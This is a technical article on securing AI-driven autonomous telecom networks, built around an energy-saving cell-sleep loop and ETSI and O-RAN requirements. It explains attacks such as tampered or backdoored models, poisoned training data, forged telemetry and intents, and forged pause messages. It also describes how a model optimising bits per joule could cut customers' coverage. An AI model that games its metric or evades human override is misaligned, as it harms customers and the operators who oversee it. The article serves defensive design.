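# Security architecture for autonomous telecom networks: model integrity, isolation of the management system and human override

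## What an autonomous telecom network is and what has to be protected

In an autonomous telecom network, software does some or all of the work that engineers used to do in monitoring and analysing the network, deciding what to change and making the changes. Operators, the companies that run phone and internet networks, have automated individual tasks for decades. They now automate more of the judgement, largely because they have too few people to do the work by hand. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes operators with equipment from several vendors, millions of cells and service configurations, and more alarms each day than control room staff can usefully read.

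The basic concepts of autonomous networks do not depend on AI, although AI speeds up their adoption, according to *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the European standards institute ETSI. A study of network autonomy by ETSI (2026) separates automation, which works within circumstances its designers foresaw, from autonomy, which adapts to circumstances they did not foresee and is less predictable as a result. This makes an autonomous network harder to secure, because an engineer can write down in advance what a fixed rule should do and check its behaviour against that, but nobody has a complete list of what an adaptive model should do.

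The security of such a network therefore depends on knowing that the software controlling it is the software someone approved, keeping the computers that manage the network separate from the network itself, and making sure people can switch the automation off.

### One loop, followed through a night

A mobile network has layers of cells, with coverage cells serving wide areas and smaller booster cells on other frequencies adding capacity where crowds gather. At three in the morning a booster cell may use power while serving almost nobody, so operators let software put it to sleep. Nilmar Seccomandi David, who directs autonomous networks at the Spanish operator Telefónica, estimates that ordinary power-saving features cut a radio network's energy use by around 20–30%, and that AI might save another 5–10% by improving when and how those features run. The figures come from a conference talk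 reported in Operator Watch's *Why Telefónica’s Journey to Autonomous Network Level 4 Depends on Operations* (2026).

ETSI's *LTE; 5G; Management and orchestration; Energy efficiency of 5G* (2026) describes a closed-loop procedure, a repeating cycle of monitoring, analysis, decision and execution that runs without a person approving each round. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the rules for 4G and 5G, wrote the specification.

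In the monitoring stage, an energy-saving function in the management system collects traffic-load measurements from the booster cell and from the coverage cells that could stand in for it. Measurements that equipment sends to the management system and its models are called telemetry. In the analysis stage, the function compares the load with thresholds set by the operator. It may also consider what customers are using the cell for, since industrial control tolerates less disruption than web browsing. If the operator uses a trained model, it runs in this stage and in the decision stage, when the function decides to put the booster cell to sleep. Execution is a command that changes an attribute of the cell. The cell can first hand its remaining phones to neighbouring cells. It then powers down and reports its new state to the function.

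Waking the cell follows the same four stages but uses different telemetry. A sleeping cell has no traffic to count, so the function monitors the coverage cells and wakes the booster when they need more capacity. Some booster cells can also run a probe, measuring conditions around them without carrying traffic, before the function decides whether to wake them.

Human operators, who are outside this cycle, choose the thresholds and list which cells may cover for which. Under ETSI's energy specification, they should also be able to wake a single cell by command or disable the function entirely for a booster cell. For the centralised function, 3GPP's machine-readable data model has a true-or-false setting named cesSwitch, which ligan's *Update _3gpp-nr-nrm-cesmanagementfunction.yang* describes as determining whether the function is on or off. A 3GPP working draft also provides for a loop to report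 its status to a human operator.

In a distributed version, the base station makes the decision itself, within policies the operator has set, and notifies the operator of the change. In open radio networks, the software may instead be an application on a RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform for control applications, often from third parties.

Under ETSI's energy specification, a sleeping cell does not count as an outage or a fault, and going to sleep should raise no alarm. This is sensible, because the control room would otherwise receive a flood of false alarms every night. But it also means that no alarm is raised when software wrongly puts a cell to sleep. The change of state is recorded only in a notification, which somebody has to look for.

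### The network and the system that manages it

The operational network is the equipment and links that carry customers' traffic and the signalling that sets it up. The management system is the computers, software and links that engineers, and increasingly models, use to configure, monitor and repair the operational network. ETSI (2024) counts both as parts of an autonomous network in its specification of autonomy levels. They need to be treated separately for security because the management system controls the operational network.

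Each cell appears in the management system as a managed object, a record of the cell's settings and state. ETSI lists four basic operations on such objects: create, read, modify and delete. The energy-saving command that puts a cell to sleep is a "modify". The same operation can change the cell's other settings, so anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure as much of the network as the operator's access rules allow. A customer's phone can influence the management system only very weakly, by changing the load that a cell reports.

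Automation creates more ways to attack a network. Chollon (2022) sorts the threats to automated network management into five classes, including attacks on open programming interfaces, on the goals that people give the software, on closed loops and on AI models.

If the management system reaches equipment over the operational network, a failure in that network can also cut off the access needed to repair it. Out-of-band management avoids this by using links that do not depend on the operational network, but the operator has to build and maintain those links as well.

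### The levels, and what a level measures

The industry grades autonomy from 0 to 5 on a scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom companies. *Autonomous Networks, supporting tomorrow's ICT business* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compares the scale to the levels of automation in cars and does not count Levels 0 and 1 as autonomous networks. ETSI's version divides the work into the four stages of the loop plus "intent handling", which means turning a goal into detailed instructions and checking afterwards whether the network has met the goal.

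ETSI's *5G; Study on enhancement of autonomous network levels* (2024) works the scale out for radio energy saving.

| Level | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Collects some of the data and carries out some of the changes that people specify | All analysis and all decisions |
| 2 | Carries out all changes; finds wasteful cells and helps to trace the cause, by criteria that people set | Forecast traffic, work out the remedy and choose it |
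| 3 | Forecasts traffic and chooses which cells sleep, within limits that people set | Set thresholds and judge whether the goal was met |
| 4 | Turns a stated goal into thresholds, runs the whole loop and checks the result | State the goal, and possibly rules for interpreting it |
| 5 | The entire workflow, in all scenarios | No task in the workflow |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 deserves the most attention from a security engineer. At Level 4 the software itself works out the load below which a cell may sleep. At Level 3 a person sets that threshold, so anyone can check the software's behaviour against it.

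According to ETSI, at every level a decision that a person has reviewed outranks one that the system generated. This is a good rule, but it only applies when a person and the system disagree, and people do not normally review decisions in a Level 4 loop. To override the system, someone must first notice the problem and then have a working control to act with. Forbes and colleagues consider human oversight essential at Level 4 for strategic decisions and exceptions, and say that designing this collaboration between people and the system is an unsolved challenge.

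An autonomy level applies to a defined task, such as handling faults in the radio network, and not to a whole network, though announcements tend to obscure this. Telecoms Tech News points to the applicability row in TM Forum's own table, which gives "select scenarios" for Level 4 and "all scenarios" only for Level 5. In June 2026, NBN Co, Australia's broadband wholesaler, earned a Level 4 validation with the vendor Ericsson for a single task, keeping its fixed wireless service going when atmospheric conditions bend the radio signals. The system uses an AI agent and can roll back its own fixes. Even for this task, the claim of no human intervention covers only the standard flow of operations.

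Telefónica reported 12 Level 4 use cases across Spain, Brazil and Germany at the end of 2025. They include repairing faults in the Spanish internet-protocol (IP) network, planning fibre routes and upgrading the German 5G core without interrupting service, but not putting cells to sleep. A newer count, in Telefónica's *Autonomous Networks, AI, and Advanced Automation*, is 15 at Level 4 out of more than 500 AI use cases in production, or about 3%.

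Telefónica's average autonomy score was 3.42 at the end of 2025, up from roughly 1.1 when its programme began in 2021, and it aims for 3.75 by 2028 and 4 by 2030. According to Operator Watch, the company scores each part of the network, such as IP, transport, radio and cloud, separately for planning, testing, deployment and operations, then combines the scores across three countries. IP is the most autonomous part in all three and cloud the least. The average is useful to a board, but it does not show whether a person is in the control loop for a particular cell.

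By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, but it placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3 overall. The research firm TeckNexus tracked 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from handling exceptions.

### Checking that a model is the right one

A trained model is a file, and cryptography offers several ways to check which file is running and where it came from.

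A hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one signed. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that both sides trust, that a public key belongs to a particular company or machine. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a model or a piece of data came from and what was done to it. For a model, this includes who trained it, on which data, who tested it and who approved it. Attestation is a signed report by which a running machine proves to another what software it has loaded. It usually relies on a protected chip, because a machine under an attacker's control could otherwise send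 a false report.

For the energy-saving model, the vendor would sign the file and supply its provenance. The operator would test that version and record its hash. The server would check the signature and hash before loading the model, then attest to what it had loaded. These steps support model integrity, which means that the model in use is the one that was approved, unaltered and from a known source.

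The matching property for telemetry is input integrity, meaning that data reach the model unaltered from their stated source. Input integrity does not guarantee that the data are true, just as a valid signature on a model does not indicate whether the model is good.

### Three ways for the loop to fail

If an attacker replaces the energy-saving model with one that underestimates every cell's load, the network puts busy cells to sleep, even though the thresholds are unchanged, the telemetry is accurate and the commands come from the usual server. An engineer who loads last year's version by mistake can do similar damage. Checking model integrity protects against both, because the wrong file's hash won't match the approved model's and the server can reject it.

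An intruder who breaches the management system with valid credentials can send sleep commands directly, bypassing the model, and every check on the model will still pass. Losing contact with the management system is also harmful. If the links fail at four in the morning, the booster cells are asleep, and in the centralised design the command to wake them has to come from outside. By eight the coverage cells are congested. The distributed design would cope better, since ETSI lets a coverage cell reactivate a booster when it detects that it needs the capacity, but the operator could no longer change the base stations' policies or turn the function off. Isolating the management system protects against both problems by keeping the ways in from other networks few and well guarded, and by providing out-of-band links that keep working when the operational network fails.

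The remaining threat is an authentic model, properly signed and running on a sound server, that makes bad decisions nobody can stop. The safeguard is human override, a control that lets a person pause, reverse or disable autonomous behaviour. A guard rail, which is a check separate from the model, can give that person time to act by blocking or holding a decision before it changes the network. For instance, it could prevent more than a set share of a district's cells from sleeping at once. An ETSI description of closed loops allows for something similar, through rules and policies that set the conditions for autonomous operation.

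An override also needs a safe state, which is a configuration that the network can return to and people can run once automation is off. Energy saving has an unusually simple one, in which every cell is awake and the operator pays for the extra electricity. If David's figure of 20–30% savings is right, a network that turned off all its power-saving features would use about 25–43% more energy than it did with them on. Turning off only the AI and keeping the ordinary features would increase energy use far less. A loop that reroutes traffic around a broken fibre has no such simple safe state, because the old configuration may rely on that fibre.

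The safeguards depend on one another more than this matching suggests. The off switch for centralised energy saving, for example, is a setting in the management system. If an intruder controls that system, or a fault has cut it off, operators cannot use the switch.

### Attackers, faulty inputs and model errors

If a booster cell is in sleep mode at noon while the area it covers is crowded, the cause may be an attacker, a faulty measurement or a mistake by the model. Control-room staff may see the same congestion in each case, but each cause needs different defences.

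If the load counter on a coverage cell sticks at its night-time value, the function does not detect the morning rush and never wakes the booster. Hashes, signatures and attestation can all pass, because the equipment is genuine and the cell really did send the measurement. Checking the counter against independent data, such as the cell's energy use, the number of connected phones, or a probe by the booster itself, can catch the fault.

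An attacker can produce the same false reading on purpose and choose the other values to match. Comparing readings works well against accidents because a broken counter leaves the other values inconsistent with its false reading. Signatures help against somebody who alters telemetry on its way to the model, but they fail against somebody who has stolen a signing key or taken over the base station, because the false data are then correctly signed. An attacker inside the management system can also disable the guard rails and the override.

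In a model error, every file is authentic and every measurement is correct. ETSI's energy specification shows how one could arise. It sets one target for the function, energy efficiency, which it defines as data volume divided by energy consumption, in bits per joule. In an invented example, a booster and its coverage cell together carry 900 gigabits in an hour and use 10 megajoules, which is 90,000 bits per joule. With the booster asleep, they use 6 megajoules. If the coverage cell picks up all the traffic, efficiency rises to 150,000 bits per joule. If a third of the traffic is lost because some customers are out of the coverage cell's reach, efficiency still rises to 100,000 bits per joule, even though those customers have lost service. The ratio rises whenever traffic falls by a smaller percentage than energy use.

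ETSI states that sleeping cells should not cause coverage holes, and lets the operator decide how much effect on coverage and quality is acceptable. But the ratio doesn't include those limits, so a model that optimizes only the ratio will not account for them unless someone builds them in or enforces them with a guard rail. Better telemetry may not expose the problem. In an example from ETSI's autonomy study, a customer reports stuttering video while every performance indicator is normal.

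Which repair works also depends on the cause. Restoring the previous model fixes a model error, provided the older version did not share it, but does not fix a stuck counter. Turning the loop off and waking every cell works in both cases, even before anyone knows the cause. It works against an attacker only if the attacker cannot reach the switch or the path from the switch to the cells.

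## ETSI's security requirements for closed control loops

ETSI's industry group on zero-touch network and service management (ZSM) writes specifications for closed loops, and three of its documents cover the security of these loops. A 2021 threat study (ZSM 010) and a January 2026 report (ZSM 017) analyse dangers and suggest remedies but are not binding. A 2024 specification (ZSM 014) sets requirements for anyone who claims to follow it. The group's web page, *Industry Specification Group (ISG) Zero Touch Network and Service Management (ZSM)*, describes the ultimate target as networks that run and repair themselves "without further human intervention". That aim helps explain why the group's security work relies far more on automatic reactions than on people.

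### Scoring threats by impact and likelihood

ETSI's *General Security Aspects* (2021) gives each threat two ratings, one for the damage to the operator's business and one for the likelihood of an incident. It combines them into a risk score from 0 to 8, using a table from the international risk-management standard ISO/IEC 27005. Most of the printed scores equal the sum of the two ratings, with very low counted as 0, low as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4. A score of 0–2 is low risk, 3–5 is medium and 6–8 is high.

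In the entry on tampered AI modules, an attacker alters the software between the supplier and the operator. ETSI rates both impact and likelihood as high, which gives a risk score of 6, also rated high. High impact means that the management system can no longer perform at least one of its main functions, with significant but manageable losses. ETSI recommends checking the source and integrity of the code whenever the operator deploys or updates it.

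The entry on tampered collected data has the same two ratings but a printed score of 5, a medium risk. This looks like a misprint, because other threats with two high ratings score 6. An operator that relied on the printed score and addressed high risks first would leave false telemetry for later. The study has other such errors (guessing passwords by brute force scores 6, although its ratings add up to 5), so it is safer to recompute the scores from the ratings. A separate entry covers tampering with management data in general, including measurements, configuration files and logs, and scores the maximum of 8, so an engineer could score the same false measurement as 8 or 5 depending on which table they use.

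ETSI describes the ratings as general best practice and expects organisations to adjust them. It also assumes that no security controls exist yet, so the ratings are more useful for deciding what to protect than for judging a network already in service.

In the entry on collected data, the attacker may be an intruder who has gained extra privileges or an employee who already has them. ETSI recommends integrity protection and strict access control. Access control does little against an employee whose job requires access to the data, so protection against that employee depends mainly on integrity protection, which only helps if the employee cannot also sign the altered data.

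The study also lists eleven accidental threats, among them misconfiguration, disk errors and natural disasters. None covers an unaltered model making a bad decision from accurate data. An entry on design errors in AI modules comes closest, but the only consequence ETSI gives is that an adversary could exploit them. The energy-saving model that worsens customers' coverage to optimize bits per joule would do so without any adversary.

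To cover attacks specific to machine learning, ETSI selected 21 techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, an open-source catalogue. It then looked for countermeasures in another ETSI group's work on securing AI and found them for 12. The other nine are four ways of gathering information about a model or copying it, and five conventional computer attacks. ETSI left countermeasures for these nine to later work.

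### Signed packages and what a signature leaves out

The requirements in ETSI's *ZSM security aspects* (2024) all state that the architecture "shall support capability" to do something. A compliant design must therefore be able to carry out a check, but this wording does not specify how often the operator runs the check or what counts as passing.

Under requirement SA-01, the architecture must be able to check that a software package is authentic and intact. Under SA-02, it must also be able to check the package's digital signature, to confirm that the package comes from a trusted supplier and that nobody has tampered with it. Both requirements apply to software that provides management services, such as the energy-saving function. Four other requirements cover preparation and testing: a security baseline for each piece of software, security policies, tests for known vulnerabilities, and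 a check that the configuration complies with the policies.

A note under SA-02 leaves supply-chain transparency out of the specification and refers to SCITT, a draft internet architecture for services that register software and let others validate it. This omission matters because a signature identifies the key that signed a package but doesn't show how the package was built. If an attacker breaks into the supplier's build system and inserts malicious code before the supplier signs the package, it still passes SA-01 and SA-02. A shared register would not prevent that attack, but it could help customers establish which versions a supplier had released and notice if they had received one that nobody else had.

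SA-01 and SA-02 refer to software packages, not model files. If the vendor ships the model inside the package, the signature covers it. But if the operator retrains the energy-saving model every week on its own traffic data, the unchanged package keeps its valid signature, while the vendor never signed the model that now decides which cells sleep. To maintain model integrity, the operator would have to sign and record each retrained version itself.

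### Monitoring, incidents and forged intents

SA-07 to SA-09 add to the signature checks made before software runs. They require the architecture to be able to monitor software in service for anomalous behaviour, report any anomalies and trigger a remedy. ETSI's examples of remedies are changing the security policies, installing a patch, upgrading the software and quarantining it.

If the energy-saving function began changing antenna settings, for example, monitoring could detect the unusual commands and quarantine could cut the function off. But the cells it had already put to sleep would stay asleep, and in the centralised design nothing would be left to wake them. ETSI's examples do not include returning the network to a safe state, so an operator has to design that step separately.

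Eleven requirements, Sec-Cla-01 to Sec-Cla-11, concern closed loops specifically. The architecture must be able to detect security incidents in a loop automatically, notify the loop's authorised users and react automatically, including when an incident involves several related loops. It must also protect personal data, credentials, management data and the loop's notifications. Finally, it must find vulnerabilities in the loop's components and recommend ways to reduce the resulting risks.

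Sec-Cla-11 covers forged intents. Because an intent gives only the goal, a small change to its wording can have large effects. ETSI's later report, *Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (2026), gives an example with a network slice, a virtual network that an operator sets aside for a particular customer or use. The intent specifies a high security level for web traffic from the slice to the internet. The software translates "high" into a firewall, a system that inspects the contents of traffic and one that blocks intrusions. An attacker who changes "high" to "low" leaves the slice with only the firewall, even though every later step in the loop works correctly.

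A signature on the intent would expose this change unless the attacker had taken over an account authorized to set the goal. For that case, an operator needs a separate rule, such as a minimum security level for each slice that no single intent can lower.

### Testing a model against attack

Three requirements, SAI-01 to SAI-03, apply to AI models already in use. The architecture must be able to analyse and predict threats to a model, evaluate its robustness against attacks, and recommend or trigger measures that reduce the risk.

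In the evaluation ETSI describes, a test service runs the model in an isolated environment and simulates attacks on it, such as poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead it, and attempts to copy the model or extract its training data. An analysis service combines the results with information on known vulnerabilities, patterns of use and the likely business damage. It compares the resulting risk with the level the operator has said it will tolerate, and either accepts the risk or recommends an action such as retraining, replacing, pausing or terminating the model. ETSI suggests retraining the model to deal with a hidden backdoor and hardening it against misleading inputs.

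Testing a model against deliberate attacks can reveal weaknesses that a signature check would miss, since a signature only confirms that the model is the one the operator approved. The operator also needs to test normal performance, because a model that resists every attack in the tests could still put the wrong cells to sleep on an ordinary night.

ZSM 014 requires less than its use of the word "shall" suggests. In the part that defines the services, every capability of the three AI model services is optional. Attestation and the services that check software packages and monitor behaviour are optional across management domains, the separately managed parts of a network. The six access-control services are mandatory across domains: two for authentication, two for authorisation, one for security logs and one for audits. An operator buying a system described as compliant with ZSM 014 can therefore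 expect controls on who may use a management service, but would need to ask separately whether the product tests its models.

### Threats at each stage of the loop

The 2026 report covers the loop one stage at a time. The table below gives the threats ETSI lists, with invented examples from the energy-saving loop.

| Stage | Threats | Example in the energy-saving loop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Altered or leaked measurements; altered logs; abuse or bypass of authentication | A busy coverage cell reports a low load, so its booster stays asleep |
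| Analysis | Altered results; altered conditions for detecting a problem | An intruder raises the congestion threshold, and the loop misses the morning rush |
| Decision | Stolen models; altered assessments of a model; altered training data; leaked knowledge of past problems | After retraining on false data, the model treats a busy shopping street as empty on Saturdays |
| Execution | Exhausted resources; altered inventory or service catalogue; stolen network map | The inventory includes a coverage cell that engineers have removed, so putting its booster to sleep leaves a coverage hole |

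In ETSI's framework, model assessments determine whether to retrain, replace, pause or terminate a model. Anyone who can alter these assessments can keep a bad model in service, or have a good one withdrawn, without touching the model itself. An automatic stop is therefore only as reliable as the assessment that triggers it, and the operator should prevent anyone who can change the model from accessing the assessment results.

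Altered logs cause a similar problem. They can hide an attack from investigators, and they can also give the loop false information about the equipment's health, which it monitors using logs.

ETSI's countermeasures are less specific than the threats it lists. For six of the thirteen threats in the four stages, it recommends the same two measures, data integrity protection and strict access control. One of the six is theft of the network map, which integrity protection cannot prevent because stealing the map only requires reading it.

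The report covers less than its stage-by-stage layout suggests. ETSI worked from its 2021 list of deliberate threats, so the report does not cover accidental faults such as a stuck load counter. It also does not score threats by impact or likelihood. Its decision stage includes stolen models and altered training data, but not an attacker replacing the model in use. The 2021 list covers that in its entry on tampered AI modules, so an engineer needs both documents.

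ETSI also distinguishes loops by who assembles them. An operator can build a made-to-order loop from components, possibly from several vendors, and the connections between the components give an attacker more to study and exploit. A ready-made loop comes complete from a vendor and is built outside the operator's framework. An attacker could use a vulnerability in such a loop to reach other loops and eventually the whole management system.

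### When one loop depends on another

Large networks need many loops, often in different management domains. The radio and core networks may be separate domains, and their owners may not protect them equally well. In a hierarchy, a superior loop sets goals for subordinate loops and resolves conflicts between them. A subordinate loop that cannot meet its goal passes the problem to the superior loop.

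This lets a false message in one domain cause real changes in another. ETSI takes an example from a 2020 paper by Benzaid and Taleb, in which an attacker sends a fake fault report to the monitoring stage. The loop then allocates more capacity to a problem that does not exist, and enough fake reports could exhaust the available resources. In another ETSI example, one domain is overloaded and the superior loop gives part of the work to a loop elsewhere. If an attacker has falsified the location of the equipment concerned, the second loop makes its changes in the wrong place.

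A superior loop may also pass knowledge, such as models, lists of known causes and recommended repairs, from one domain to another so that the second does not have to learn from scratch. Altered knowledge would spread between domains in the same way.

Peer loops, which cooperate without either controlling the other, are harder to defend. ETSI points out that neither loop is responsible for the other, especially across domains, so an attack on one can disrupt the other, and nobody has the authority to secure both.

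ETSI also describes attacks on the messages that pause and resume loops, in which an attacker impersonates an authorised user or intercepts and alters a message. These messages can carry instructions for subordinate loops, so one forgery may affect several loops. A forged "pause" could stop useful automation during a fault, and a forged "resume" could restart a loop that an engineer had stopped because it was causing harm. An override therefore needs at least as much protection as the loop it controls, and the engineer needs a way to confirm that the loop has stopped.

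### Trust scores and temporary permissions

To reduce these risks, ETSI proposes a "trust engine" that scores loops while they run. In ETSI's example, a superior loop detects a possible breach of a service agreement and requests scores for two subordinate loops in different domains. The engine collects data about both from the domains' management services. The first loop has raised three anomaly alerts in 24 hours, has delays of 200 milliseconds and contains a known software vulnerability, so it scores 40 out of 100. The second has 95% uptime, no security breaches and delays of 50 milliseconds, and scores 90.

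The superior loop can then quarantine the first loop and let the second one route traffic. Once the first loop is patched, it can request a new evaluation. The engine records each score, possibly on a blockchain, and the data used to calculate it carry digital signatures so that nobody can later deny having supplied them.

The proposal sensibly recognises that a loop can become less trustworthy over time, but the scores are much less convincing. ETSI gives no formula for them and suggests that a machine-learning model could calculate them, which would add another model for the operator to protect. The example treats 95% uptime as high, although that means about 18 days of downtime a year.

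The source of the data is also a problem, because if an intruder controls a domain, its management services may report excellent figures, correctly signed. Slow responses lower the score, so an attacker might also get a healthy loop quarantined by flooding its connection with traffic. An operator could reduce both risks by using measurements from outside the domain and keeping performance separate from evidence of compromise. ETSI acknowledges that the evaluation process needs more detailed standards.

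Its proposals for access control are more concrete. Each loop would have its own identity and only the permissions that its role requires. It could receive permission for a single task, which the system would withdraw automatically when the task ended. The system would log every access attempt and could isolate a loop that broke the rules. For the energy-saving function, this could mean permission to change only the sleep setting of listed booster cells, and only between midnight and six. An intruder with stolen credentials could then do only limited damage.

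ETSI would also vary which services a loop makes available to others. One sample policy opens the network inventory to loops in a hierarchy only if their trust score is above 80 and nobody has declared a security incident. If a loop's trust score drops during a session, the system can end the session.

Such rules can hinder the response to an emergency. ETSI warns that a loop may fail to provide services that others legitimately need. Elsewhere in the report, it says that a loop might have to open up more of its functions during a critical incident, but the sample policy does the opposite. Human override faces the same difficulty because the 2024 specification recommends denying all access that the policies do not explicitly allow. An operator therefore has to write the permission for an emergency stop in advance and make sure that a falling trust score cannot cancel it.

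The 2026 report uses "should" for all 24 capabilities it proposes, and ETSI may refine them into requirements or drop them after further assessment.

### No requirement for a human stop

The 2024 specification does not require an operator to give people a control that stops a closed loop. Sec-Cla-03 and Sec-Cla-04 call for automatic reactions to incidents. Sec-Cla-02 calls for notifying the loop's authorised users, but in ETSI's terminology these can be other programs as well as a portal acting for an administrator. A system could therefore meet all eleven closed-loop requirements without any person learning of an incident in time to act.

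The specification mentions pausing or terminating an AI model as a way to reduce risk. An administrator with the right permissions might be able to trigger this, but the service is optional. Stopping a model also does not necessarily stop the loop that uses it. If its model is paused, the energy-saving loop might switch to fixed thresholds, keep following its last plan or do nothing, and ETSI does not define which. ZSM 009, another specification from the same group, describes controls for pausing a loop, but the security requirements do not require a way for a human to stop it.

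A good argument for automatic reaction is that an attack on a management system can spread faster than a person can read an alarm. But detection systems make mistakes, and an automatic reaction to a false alarm can cause an outage, so someone has to be able to reverse the reaction. Requiring a human stop would not slow the automatic reaction, since the system could still act first and a person could overrule it afterwards.

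To overrule the system sensibly, a person would need to know why it acted. ETSI's 2021 study proposed a capability for tracing AI decisions, to support security audits. The 2024 specification has no matching requirement, although it requires logs of who accessed which service. It also refers to a separate specification, ZSM 012, for managing trust in AI models. The future work listed in ETSI's 2026 report includes explaining to people why the system judged a loop untrustworthy or what triggered a countermeasure.

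Progress has been slower than the industry once expected. In the 2020 white paper on autonomous networks, Bai and colleagues wrote that such a network explains its decisions and is not a "black box". They also expected the machine to notify a person whenever it had made a decision.

### Keeping security on when autonomy is off

Bai and colleagues set out principles for securing autonomous networks in a paper marked as not an official ETSI position. One is that security is always on and nobody can remove or disable it. Another is that the network should act only on data with proof of provenance, under policies open to scrutiny. They also want security to rest on "hard anchors", trusted components that the other protections can refer to.

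An off switch for automation is compatible with a rule that nobody can disable security, because the switch removes only the software's power to choose and carry out changes by itself. The rule covers the provisions that establish who is giving a command, whether they may give it, whether the software is genuine and what happened afterwards. When an engineer turns off the energy-saving loop, the system should still check the engineer's identity, verify signatures and keep its logs. These protections may matter even more then, because people are making changes by hand, often in a hurry.

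The distinction is harder to apply when the security system is autonomous. If a security loop wrongly quarantined healthy software across the network, and "always on" covered everything the loop does, nobody would be allowed to stop it. A workable reading is that the checks and logging stay on permanently, but an authorised person can suspend the automatic responses. The loop would still detect anomalies and raise alarms, while people decided what to quarantine.

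Bai and colleagues have a related core concern, which they describe as a form of insider attack in which the autonomous network attacks itself. They expect the danger to change as autonomy increases. They propose closer monitoring for harmful behaviour, but recognise that this could lead the system to treat every new application as an adversary. A person needs to be able to correct mistakes of this kind.

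The provenance principle helps against forged telemetry because a loop that follows it rejects any measurement whose source it cannot verify. Like a signature, it does not protect against a stuck counter. It also does not specify what the loop should do after rejecting data. If a certificate expires overnight and the coverage cells' measurements fail the check, a loop that does nothing leaves the booster cells asleep as the morning traffic builds. For energy saving, the better rule is to wake the boosters whenever reliable data are missing. Because doing nothing is not always safe, each loop needs its own rule for missing data.

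### The ITU's plan for more specific requirements

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, has begun work on a standard of its own. Its standards arm, ITU-T, added *Security requirements for Artificial Intelligence enhanced Telecommunication operation and management* (2026), working number X.srAITOM, to its work programme on 10 June 2026, with a target date of the last quarter of 2028. The listed supporters are China Unicom, CNIC and CICT.

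According to the proposal, the project is needed because current international standards "only provide generic security requirements" and lack requirements for each layer of an AI-based management system and each stage of its models' life cycle. The planned standard would cover the AI engine, the pipeline for developing and operating models, and a marketplace layer through which customers use AI functions. The threats in its scope include stolen models, poisoned data, misleading inputs and unauthorised use of AI capabilities.

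The criticism is fair for the 2024 specification, where ETSI requires the ability to detect anomalies or test a model's robustness but sets no threshold or test to pass. It applies less to the 2026 report, which analyses threats stage by stage but is only a study. The ITU project lists ETSI's technical committee on securing AI among its contacts but not the zero-touch group, so the two bodies may repeat each other's work.

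The zero-touch group is moving towards more autonomous software. Its terms of reference, which ETSI approved in October 2025, include multi-agent systems and security for automated processes (ETSI, 2025). According to ETSI's *Work Item Plan* (2026), a specification for evaluating agents in network management reached its final draft in October 2026, two years before the ITU standard is due. That standard's published scope covers access control, audit and the security of models throughout their life cycle, but it does not mention a control that lets people stop the automation.

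## Signing and checking models and applications in open radio networks

In a conventional radio network, one vendor supplies the whole base station and the software that manages it, and the equipment arrives with that vendor's certificates already installed. An open radio network splits the base station into parts joined by published interfaces, so the operator can buy the parts from different companies and run control applications from others. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body that writes the specifications for these networks, has had to add rules for managing certificates across several vendors. Operators also have to decide whether to let software from a small outside company, which may include a trained model, change how their cells behave.

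The alliance's rules are more specific than the capabilities that ETSI's zero-touch group asks for. *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (ETSI, 2025), which the alliance wrote and ETSI republished as TS 104 104, sets out what the supplier, the operator and the server must each do with an application. Most of these rules apply whether or not the application contains AI. ETSI's text corresponds to version 9.01 of the alliance's document, which had reached version 15 by July 2026, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026). Anyone citing TS 104 104 in a contract should therefore check what the newer versions add.

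### The two controllers and what connects them

The management system of an open radio network is called service management and orchestration (SMO). It contains the slower RIC, which runs rApps, trains and updates models, and sends policies to the faster RIC. The faster RIC runs xApps and sends commands to the base station, which consists of a central unit, a distributed unit and a radio unit. Most of this software runs on shared servers called the O-Cloud.

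| Interface | Connects | Carries | Protection in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | rApps and the slower RIC | Data, model services and requests for changes | TLS |
| A1 | The slower and the faster RIC | Policies, supplementary information and support for AI models | TLS |
| E2 | The faster RIC and the central and distributed units | Measurements in one direction, commands in the other | IPsec |
| O1 | The SMO and the equipment it manages | Configuration, alarms and performance data | TLS |
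| O2 | The SMO and the O-Cloud | Instructions for deploying software on servers | TLS |

TLS and IPsec are standard protocols that encrypt messages, detect changes to them and let each end check the other's certificate.

Suppose a small company sells the energy-saving function as an xApp whose model forecasts load and chooses which booster cells may sleep. The xApp receives load measurements and sends sleep commands over E2. The operator's policies, such as a list of cells that must stay awake, reach the faster RIC over A1.

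Under SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-8, the faster RIC must confirm that A1 policies have the expected format, contain valid values and do not arrive too often, and log any failure. SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-17 sets similar checks for data from the base station. These checks would reject a reported load of 140% but accept a false load of 10%, so they do little against an attacker who sends plausible measurements.

### From the supplier to the operator's catalogue

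The supplier first tests the package and certifies it (REQ-SEC-ALM-PKG-1). ETSI gives vulnerability scans, static and dynamic testing, and penetration testing as examples of these tests. The supplier then signs the package before delivery (PKG-2) and signs each file in it separately (PKG-4). The package must contain at least the software image, the signing certificate and the signatures (PKG-3), and it needs a log of changes between versions (PKG-15).

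SEC-CTL-ALM-PKG-1 lets the supplier either hash every file and sign a table of the hashes, or sign the complete package. Both methods reveal tampering. The table also shows which file has changed, which helps an engineer tell a damaged download from an altered model. It also fits better with the PKG-4 requirement for a signature on each file.

When the package arrives, the SMO verifies the supplier's signatures on the package and on every file (PKG-5 and PKG-6). To do this, it needs the root certificate of the authority that vouches for the supplier's key. PKG-14 requires the root certificate to reach the operator through a trusted channel, separately from the package. If it came inside the package, an attacker could forge the root certificate, the supplier's certificate and the signatures so that they passed verification.

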